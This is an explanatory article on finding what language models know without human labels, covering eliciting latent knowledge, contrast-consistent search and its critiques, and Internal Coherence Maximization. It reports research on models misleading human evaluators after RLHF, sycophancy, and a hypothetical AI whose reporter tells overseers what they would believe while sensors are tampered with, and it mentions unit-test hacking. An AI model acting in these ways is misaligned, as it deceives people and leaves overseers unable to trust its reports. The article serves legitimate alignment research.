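# Finding out what language models know without human labels

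## How can a model's knowledge be found without human labels?

Unsupervised elicitation is the attempt to get a language model to apply what it knows to a task without giving it correct answers for that task. What the model knows is called latent knowledge, meaning information it holds internally, whether or not its answers express it. Researchers look for such methods because the usual ways of getting good answers from a model rely on people, who make mistakes.

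A pretrained model is trained only to predict text. Plenty of text is wrong, and a good predictor will reproduce a popular misconception when that is the most likely continuation. Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant, partly by training it on human-written examples, which contain their writers' errors, and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. If people can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the reward model will score both the same.

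RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 percentage points more of the answers, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model is old and three minutes is short, but evaluators with more time would still fail once the questions were hard enough.

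Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training affects one common error, agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose the model agrees with probability q before RLHF. To a first approximation, RLHF changes q by β · q(1 − q) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting), where β measures how strongly training optimises for reward. Agreement therefore becomes more likely even if raters favour it only slightly on average. The change is close to zero when q is already near 0 or 1.

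Developers don't need human raters when a machine can check the answers, as with unit tests or a proof checker. Most questions have no such checker, and people can't reliably label the ones that are beyond human ability.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem that later work took as its reference point. It describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage they like. Some sequences protect the diamond. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere, so it has information that the people watching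 lack.

An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations, and to train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would do well in that training. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor has computed into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. The two agree on easy cases, so the labels cannot distinguish them. When the tampering is too subtle for any person to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is missing, but the human simulator reports that it is safe. Any mistake in the labels makes the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces the mistake and so matches the labels better.

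Better labels are of limited help. Christiano and colleagues consider letting one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would fit all those labels but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case. Everyday practice is far from that. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page on the problem by the research group EleutherAI, the most common approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

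### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) set aside the worst case and asked what knowledge they could extract from the models available at the time by examining the models' activations. Activations are the lists of numbers a language model computes at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one) as it reads a text. In GPT-J, one of the models they used, each list has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged.

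Training a probe normally takes gold labels, which are a dataset's reference answers that researchers treat as correct. The probe therefore still depends on human labels, and on any peculiarities of the labelled examples. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that detects a deliberately planted flaw almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that RLHF had produced.

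Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains the probe using logical consistency instead of human labels. "Yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear yes-no question, so a feature that represents truth inside the model should take opposite values for the two answers. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features would behave this way.

CCS starts by writing each question twice, once with each answer. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻. Any two mutually exclusive answers will work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. CCS then runs the model on both versions and records the activations at the last token, usually from the last layer.

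The two halves of each pair differ in truth, but also in their last word, which is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. A probe that detected only the word "Yes" would give opposite, fully confident answers without detecting which half is true. To prevent this, CCS computes the mean activations of all the "Yes" halves and subtracts them from each "Yes" half, then does the same for the "No" halves. Both groups then have a mean of zero, so a linear probe must have the same average raw score on each. The probe can therefore no longer put every "Yes" on one side and every "No" on the other.

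The probe itself is a weighted sum pushed through a sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · a(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a(x) is the centred list of activations, θ holds one weight for each entry, and b is a constant. The output p(x) should be the probability that statement x is true. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

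- Consistency loss: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- Confidence loss: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to every statement would satisfy it, so CCS adds a confidence loss, which is low only when at least one statement in each pair has a probability near zero. The confidence loss alone could be minimised by calling every statement false, but the consistency loss rules this out. To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability of "yes", ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], and answers yes if the result is above 0.5.

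| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.2. These add up to slightly more than 1, as they should not, but the answer is a fairly confident yes. The third row shows the lowest loss a probe can get by giving every statement the same probability, which is 0.20. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a re-examination of the method, reports that trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on new questions, even while most of their answers were right. They had overfitted, and were often confident that both halves of a pair were true, or both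 false.

Training takes little compute because the probe is tiny. Burns and colleagues trained it from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that also needs no labels.

### Which side means "true"?

The last row of the table has the same loss as the first but the opposite answer. CCS sorts statements into two groups, and the loss doesn't determine which group is true. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) call this sign ambiguity and resolve it with labelled data. Burns and colleagues took a similar approach, scoring both ways of labelling the groups against the test set's gold labels and reporting the better one.

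That is only one bit of information, but it inflates the scores, because a method that may flip all its answers can never fall below 50%. The effect is large enough that probes with random weights average 75% on some easy datasets, according to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. CCS still beats them, but a fair comparison uses random probes as the baseline rather than 50%.

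In principle, conjunctions can show which group is the true one without labels. If CCS has put statements A and B in different groups, one is true and the other is false, so "A and B" must be false. Whichever group the probe puts "A and B" in is therefore the false one, provided the model can handle conjunctions. Burns and colleagues described this method in an appendix but left it out of their evaluation. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

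The 2022 experiments also used labels to balance the data. In every dataset, each of the two answers was correct equally often, which can't be arranged without knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS does worse on unbalanced data.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews and news topics to story endings and physical common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They used about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

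They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, which come from asking the model directly without worked examples in the prompt. Models often lean toward one answer whatever the question, so they calibrated the zero-shot method by shifting its threshold until the answers were split evenly between the two options. This calibration also relies on the datasets being balanced. They trained an ordinary probe on the gold labels as a ceiling. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The mean excludes T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.

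| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Labelled probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

CCS, a probe trained without labels, beat the models' own zero-shot answers, which surprised many people at the time. But it closed only about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and that of a probe trained with labels. Well over half of the gain came from T5, and without T5 the average gain falls below two points. On GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token and so is the closest to today's pretrained models, CCS reached 61.7%. However, the accuracy of CCS varied about half as much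 as zero-shot accuracy from one prompt wording to another.

CCS was meant mainly to recover knowledge when a model's output is false, rather than to beat zero-shot accuracy. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd answers in front of each question (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, the square root of banana is 42). This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its accuracy with CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

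The researchers point out that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the result may be due to the strangeness of the prompt rather than to a model that goes along with the nonsense while knowing better. The result also depended on which activations they used. CCS held up on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the half of the network that reads the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on activations from the decoder, which writes the output.

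Mallen and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe could recover on hard questions. CCS recovered 54% when trained only on easy questions in truthful contexts, and 15% when trained on all the data, from both truthful and untruthful contexts. A probe trained with labels on contrast pairs from the same easy questions recovered 75%. The activations therefore contained the knowledge, and CCS recovered part of it.

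Other evidence from 2022 does suggest that CCS finds information beyond what the model's output contains. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues set up DeBERTa so that its output at the final token should carry little information about the answer. On Amazon reviews, answers drawn from that output were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for CCS.

A CCS probe trained on one dataset in most cases did about as well on another dataset as a probe trained on that dataset, even when the answers changed from "positive" and "negative" to "yes" and "no". A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets. This is evidence against the idea that CCS picks up some quirk of each dataset. It does not establish that the shared feature is truth, and a later proof showed that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss.

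### How much of the work does the loss do?

The table's third row comes from a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, called the top principal component. For each question, Burns and colleagues subtracted the centred "No" activations from the centred "Yes" activations, then ran PCA on the differences. If truth is the main thing that separates the halves of a pair, the differences will form two clusters, pointing one way when "yes" is right and the opposite way when "no" is right. The top component will then run from one cluster to the other, and whether a question's position along it is positive or negative gives the answer, with the same ambiguity about which sign means "yes".

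This scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS, so a method that keeps the contrast pairs can drop the carefully designed loss and still perform nearly as well.

A little algebra explains why. Let u and v be the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction. Then

average of (u − v)² = average of u² + average of v² − 2 × average of uv

The left side is the spread that PCA maximises. On the right, the first two terms grow when the halves are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term adds to the total when u and v have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. Mallen and colleagues similarly describe the method as a search for high variance and negative correlation between contradictory statements.

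CCS resembles principal component analysis more closely than its designers intended. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7B. On Amazon reviews, the full loss gave 93% accuracy, the confidence loss alone gave 94%, and the consistency loss alone gave 67%. The consistency loss alone still gave only 64% after they used other means to block the trivial solution, in which the probe outputs 0.5 for every input, so the confidence loss must do more than rule that solution out. Their explanation is that a probe can only be confident along a direction in which the activations vary a lot, and they confirmed that the confidence loss pulls CCS toward the top principal components.

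Burns and colleagues were encouraged by the success of PCA, which they took to mean that truth is highly salient, meaning that it stands out strongly in the model's representation of the data, and is therefore easy to find. But high-variance directions are favored whether or not truth is what varies most. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose judging a direction by its consistency relative to its variance, so that a less prominent feature has a chance of being found.

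## Does a consistency test find what the model knows?

Burns and colleagues designed CCS on the assumption that very few features besides truth take opposite values in the two halves of a contrast pair. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss does not distinguish truth from any other way of dividing the questions into two groups. The paper's experiments showed that CCS often finds something other than truth.

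### Any division of the questions fits the loss

Take any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might be 1 when the correct answer is yes, but it might just as well be 1 when the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h for the "yes" half of each pair and p(x⁻) = 1 − h for the "no" half. Substituting these into the formulas for CCS gives:

- Consistency loss: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0
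- Confidence loss: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0
- Averaged answer: ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

The letter-counting probe therefore has zero loss, and it answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters. The loss compares only the two halves of each pair, so the answer to one question doesn't constrain the answer to another, and for N questions there are 2ᴺ sets of answers with zero loss.

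A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of yes-no answers, there is a new probe that gives every answer in the set and has the same loss as the original. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the one in the set, the new probe replaces both probabilities, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), with 1 minus their values. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first pair adds up to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so both miss 1 by 0.1.

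The original confidence loss does change in this example, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it counts only probabilities near 0 as confident. Farquhar and colleagues proved the second theorem for a corrected loss that treats probabilities near 1 the same way, and also used it in their experiments. The sign ambiguity of CCS is the special case in which all the answers flip together. One bit of labelled data resolves that ambiguity, but it isn't enough to identify one set of answers among 2ᴺ.

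Both theorems concern which probes exist. CCS uses a linear probe, and there may be no weighted sum of the activations that shows whether a question has an even number of letters. Even if there is one, training may find a different probe. Which probe it finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues see no principled reason to expect any of these to make a truth probe more likely. If they are right, the case for CCS has to rest on experiments.

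### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions; and the larger Chinchilla-70B. In each experiment they compared an ordinary prompt with a modified one. They ran CCS from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. They also ran PCA and k-means, which groups points that lie close together.

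In the first experiment, half the prompts, chosen at random, had the word "Banana" added to the end, and the others had "Shed". On film reviews with Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods fell to chance accuracy (50%) at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and k-means had mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on gold labels still worked well, so the activations still encoded whether a review was positive.

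This is puzzling at first, because both halves of a pair end in the same word. A feature that meant "ends in Banana" would have the same value in both halves, and its consistency loss would be high. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation, which relies on some evidence that models represent combinations of features along directions of their own. Suppose there is a direction with the value +1 when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 otherwise:

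| Added word | "Positive" half | "Negative" half | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | Positive |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | Negative |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | |

The two halves always have opposite values, as the consistency loss requires. Each column already has a mean of zero, so the centring step in CCS leaves this direction unchanged. Truth follows the same pattern, with positive and negative reviews in place of the two words.

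The methods did not always find the added words. When Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text, the correct answer was more salient than the added word, and PCA and k-means found it. CCS found the answer in some runs and the word in others. The added words also had less effect on the instruction-tuned T5. One would expect this from methods that find the most salient feature, since that feature is sometimes truth.

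### Alice's opinion

The second experiment replaced "Banana" with something more common in real datasets, a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it gave her verdict, "positive" or "negative", which the researchers had picked at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict and did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result with Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several with the instruction-tuned T5.

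The probes may not have found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a simpler feature, whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, would give the same results. If Alice's verdict is "positive", the words match in the "positive" half of the pair and differ in the "negative" half. A probe could detect this without any representation of Alice.

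The effect also varies between models. Laurito and colleagues found that only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B predicted Alice's opinion, though most probes still did no better than chance on the reviews. The effect often appeared in other models, but it was weaker than in the original experiment.

A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. In the prompt, she identified the topics of three texts but deliberately gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The methods then had to classify a text she had not yet answered. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate, and so did all the methods on the instruction-tuned T5.

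Matching words can't explain this result, but the probe might still be tracking truth. The last line of each prompt was a statement about which choice Alice makes. If she always avoids "company", the statement that she picks the wrong topic is true, so a probe that tracks truth would agree with it. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models, where CCS remained highly accurate.

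### Ordinary changes in wording

In a fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added no distracting feature and compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first prompt asked whether an answer was true. The second also told the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third gave those instructions to a fictional Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the first prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially with PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models.

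Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such instructions. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Mistral-7B with a dataset of true and false claims. A probe trained on gold labels scored 81% with all three prompts. PCA and CCS both scored 66% with the plain prompt, but with the other two PCA scored 79% each time and CCS scored 73% and 76%. The information was equally available each time, but the unsupervised methods found less of it under the plain prompt. This is evidence, at least for that dataset, against the objection that the instructions change what the model works out and so leave less knowledge to find under the plain prompt.

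Varied wording can do more damage. Mallen and colleagues wrote their questions in at least ten styles and mixed them together. On Mistral-7B, the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, no better than a probe trained on the untruthful answers. The labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every question with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back up to 52%.

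### Do CCS and PCA find the same thing?

PCA makes no explicit use of logical consistency, so if consistency were what made CCS work, the two methods should often disagree. But Farquhar and colleagues found that they agree more than independent methods would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. CCS and PCA exceeded the figure expected from their accuracies in every comparison. Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are easy for any method. Still, it supports an earlier criticism by Scott Emmons, who concluded from the 2022 results that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs.

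However, PCA and CCS can give different results. Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop after the answer rather than the answer itself. On Amazon reviews, PCA's top component then scored 53%, while CCS typically scored 93%. On statements about which country a city is in, the scores were 51% and 98%. In both cases the second principal component was highly accurate, so truth was not the feature that varied most, but CCS still found it. The CCS loss therefore adds something to PCA, though it can't guarantee that CCS will find truth.

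### Whose beliefs?

A stricter consistency test could rule out many of the arbitrary answers that the theorems allow. For instance, it could require that "A and B" be true only when A and B are both true. A probe that classified statements by their number of letters would soon fail this test. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to use such extra structure to avoid distractions as crude as "Banana" and "Shed". But they doubt that this structure would separate the model's knowledge from its representation of what somebody else believes, because another person's beliefs can be just as consistent.

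Representing writers' beliefs helps a model predict internet text, because what comes next in a document often depends on the writer's politics, culture or superstitions. A probe might therefore recover what a certain kind of writer believes. Such a probe would resemble the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described.

Burns had suggested a way around this in a December 2022 post. A model may contain several truth-like features, but if there are only a few, researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that models can represent a great many features, and that it would be useful for a model to represent the beliefs of different groups and famous people. Picking the right one could also be hard, because researchers have reliable labels mainly for easy questions, where the candidate features are most likely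 to give the same answers.

Fabien Roger had found evidence that many directions pass the consistency test. He trained 20 CCS probes in succession, each restricted to a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. These probes largely agreed with the gold labels, though, so they don't show that a model contains 20 different sets of beliefs. In other criticism from 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't identify truth.

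Direct evidence that CCS recovers other people's beliefs is weaker. Besides the experiments with Alice, the Farquhar group tried statements that implied a political stance and the mistaken beliefs that go with it, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate.

The 96 "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob, allow a more controlled test of the objection. Bob's mistakes follow a rule, so the model has to represent a character with systematic false beliefs. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

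With gold labels, a probe could distinguish true from false almost as well in Bob's prompts (0.862) as in Alice's (0.867), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CCS probes trained on Alice's easy questions also rarely switched to Bob's answers when tested on Bob's prompts.

But CCS lost most of its advantage when its training data included Bob's prompts, and PCA also got worse, recovering 36% of the gap instead of 54%. Both methods did better with only easy, truthful examples, even though methods that need no labels should in principle benefit from access to all the data. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the main strength of CCS is its tendency to find answers that don't depend on context, and that a method with labels might share it. In 2026, Anthropic tested one such method, which added the CCS loss to ordinary training on an easy labelled dataset.

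### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalization to deal with features such as "Banana" and "Shed". The method first averages the activations of the two halves of each pair. This should cancel out features with opposite values in the two halves, including truth, and leave what the halves share. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages, ideally putting "Banana" in one cluster and "Shed" in another. Finally, the method centres and rescales the "positive" and "negative" halves separately within each cluster.

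In the earlier table, every "positive" half in the "Banana" cluster has the value +1. The cluster's mean is therefore also +1, and subtracting it leaves zero. Truth survives because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews. The accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B, in percent, were:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
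| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The method barely changed the effect of prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues don't claim that it separates a model's knowledge from simulated beliefs. It also assumes that the pair averages contain no information about the right answer. If the algorithm put positive reviews in one cluster and negative reviews in another, the same subtraction would remove the information about which answer is right.

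Schouten and Bloem changed what CCS looks for. With u and v again as the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction, one version of their method scores the direction by

r = −2 × average of uv / (average of u² + average of v²)

The score is 1 when the halves are always exact opposites and −1 when they are always the same, however much the activations vary along that direction. Finding the direction with the highest score is an eigenvalue problem, a standard linear algebra calculation with an exact solution, so it needs no random starting point. The calculation also ranks the other directions. A second version drops the denominator, so it still gives some preference to directions with high variance.

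Both versions matched CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable. On datasets where CCS's results depended on its starting point, both versions generally scored between its best and worst runs. In one test of whether a sentence follows from another, for example, CCS scored from 49% to 90%, while the version without the denominator scored 82%.

The ranking also revealed a distraction that nobody had planted. COPA, one of the datasets from the 2022 experiments, asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The top direction was right only 53% of the time. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values, they found that this direction tracked whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant. For instance, it separated confronting a man who cuts into a queue from smiling at him. The second direction was right 70% of the time, slightly better than the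 best CCS run. A small gap between the top two scores can be a sign that the data contain more than one such feature, but it took gold labels to show that the second direction was closer to truth.

The other revision from 2025 checks how a probe handles negation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired harmful statements with safe ones, often by adding or removing "not", and followed each statement with "Yes" and with "No". They then calculated a contradiction index from the probe's four outputs:

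p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

The index is low when the probe gives one statement a high probability and the other a low one. For example, probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14 give an index of 0.20, while 0.85 and 0.88 give 0.77. On the larger models among the 16 tested, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by an average of 0.32. The index differed by only 0.07 between pairs that differed by "not" and pairs with freer rewording. The probes were therefore responding to the negation itself, not just to an extra word.

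Sadiekh and colleagues intended this to check probes, not to make them more accurate. The check does not depend on which statement the probe accepts. In their worked examples, the index is 0.17 for a probe that accepts the safe statement and 0.20 for one that accepts the harmful statement.

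## Can a model label its own training data as well as people can?

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) as a substitute for human labels. A pretrained model labels the training examples, then trains on its own labels. ICM scores the labels for a whole set of questions together, whereas CCS scores each question on its own. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Jiaxin Wen had also led the 2024 study of RLHF and misleading answers, and Collin Burns had led the work on CCS.

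ICM uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. It turns each example into a claim followed by "I think this Claim is" and measures how likely the model is to continue with "True" or "False". The prompt first shows other claims with their labels. This is few-shot prompting, or many-shot prompting when there are a hundred or more examples, and a pretrained model tends to continue whatever pattern the examples follow.

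### The score

ICM gives each set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D), with P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim xᵢ, the model is given all the other claims with their labels, and the formula takes the log of the probability the model assigns to the label yᵢ. This log is zero when the probability is 1 and falls as the label becomes less likely. I(D) is the number of logical inconsistencies, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

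Mutual predictability is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can recognise. CCS did not require such a pattern. The letter-counting labels, for example, satisfy the CCS loss but are mutually predictable only if the model can work out the rule from examples.

The second term is meant to rule out the easiest pattern to recognise, which is the same label for every claim. People write a simple rule for each task, for instance that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, or that A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

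Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims, reworded slightly here:

1. Lying is less harmful than honesty.
2. Honesty is less harmful than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (making code pass its tests without making it work) is less harmful than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is less harmful than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. That leaves four of the sixteen possible sets of labels. The table gives the scores for three of these and for the set in which every label is "True", using α = 50 and probabilities invented for illustration. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

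| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α · P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.6 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.3 | −241 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The first row scores highest among the consistent sets. The labels in the second row also follow one pattern, but it reverses the meaning of "harmful", so the model assigns them a lower probability. CCS needed gold labels to identify which of its two groups was true, whereas ICM can get this from the wording of the task. The third row labels lying as harmful but hacking tests as harmless, so neither pair of labels helps the model predict the other.

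With these numbers, though, the last row has the highest score, because four inconsistencies lower it very little when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found in practice that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly.

### The search

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to check. ICM looks for a good set by simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on, so that it doesn't get stuck, and fewer as it goes along. It starts by giving random labels to eight examples and then repeats four steps:

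1. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that the consistency rule links to labelled ones are 100 times as likely to come up.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the other labels.
3. Fix contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the changes if the score has gone up. If it has changed by Δ ≤ 0, keep them with probability exp(Δ/T).

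The temperature T falls from 10 according to T = 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), where n is the iteration number, and never goes below 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and a 2% chance at the thousandth. Step 3 comes before step 4 so that one correct label can overturn several wrong ones that agree with each other. Otherwise the search would reject the correct label for contradicting them.

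ICM starts with eight labels as a compromise. With no labels, the model has too little context to understand the task and does little better than chance. The search often gets stuck in a bad solution if the whole dataset starts with random labels. In tests with 128 examples, ICM needed two to four steps per example.

### How good are the labels?

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from Meta, on four tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model judges whether a proposed solution is correct. On TruthfulQA it judges whether a proposed answer is true, and on Alpaca it judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The fourth task is to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The table gives test accuracy in percent for each source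 of labels, with CCS for comparison.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Gold labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| Crowdworkers | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |

ICM's labels came within about a point of gold labels wherever the table has both. On Alpaca they beat crowdworkers' labels, but by only 2.5 points, and the crowdworkers' labels were a fairly weak baseline because each training example had one person's judgment, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. CCS scored far lower, even with the best layer and the more favourable of its two signs, partly because a CCS probe doesn't change the model, while the other results come from fine-tuning the model or filling its prompt with examples.

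The gender task matters because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on the test pairs and 53.8% on the pairs whose labels went into the prompt. The correct answers are known because the bloggers had stated their gender. ICM reached about 80%, so a model's own labels can be much more accurate than the ones people would have given it.

These results looked so good that the researchers suspected gold labels had accidentally got into the training. They reran ICM from a file without the labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

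### A Claude assistant without human labels

In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. For the first, the pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. For the second, they trained the reward model on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. Each assistant then went through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

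Production examples can be thousands of tokens long, so hundreds of them won't fit into one prompt. The researchers used a variant of ICM that replaces prompting with fine-tuning. The model first labeled every example zero-shot. The researchers then split the data into parts, trained a copy of the model on all the parts but one, and used that copy to relabel the part left out. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one with the highest confidence and changed the others to be consistent with it. After doing this for every part, they repeated the process.

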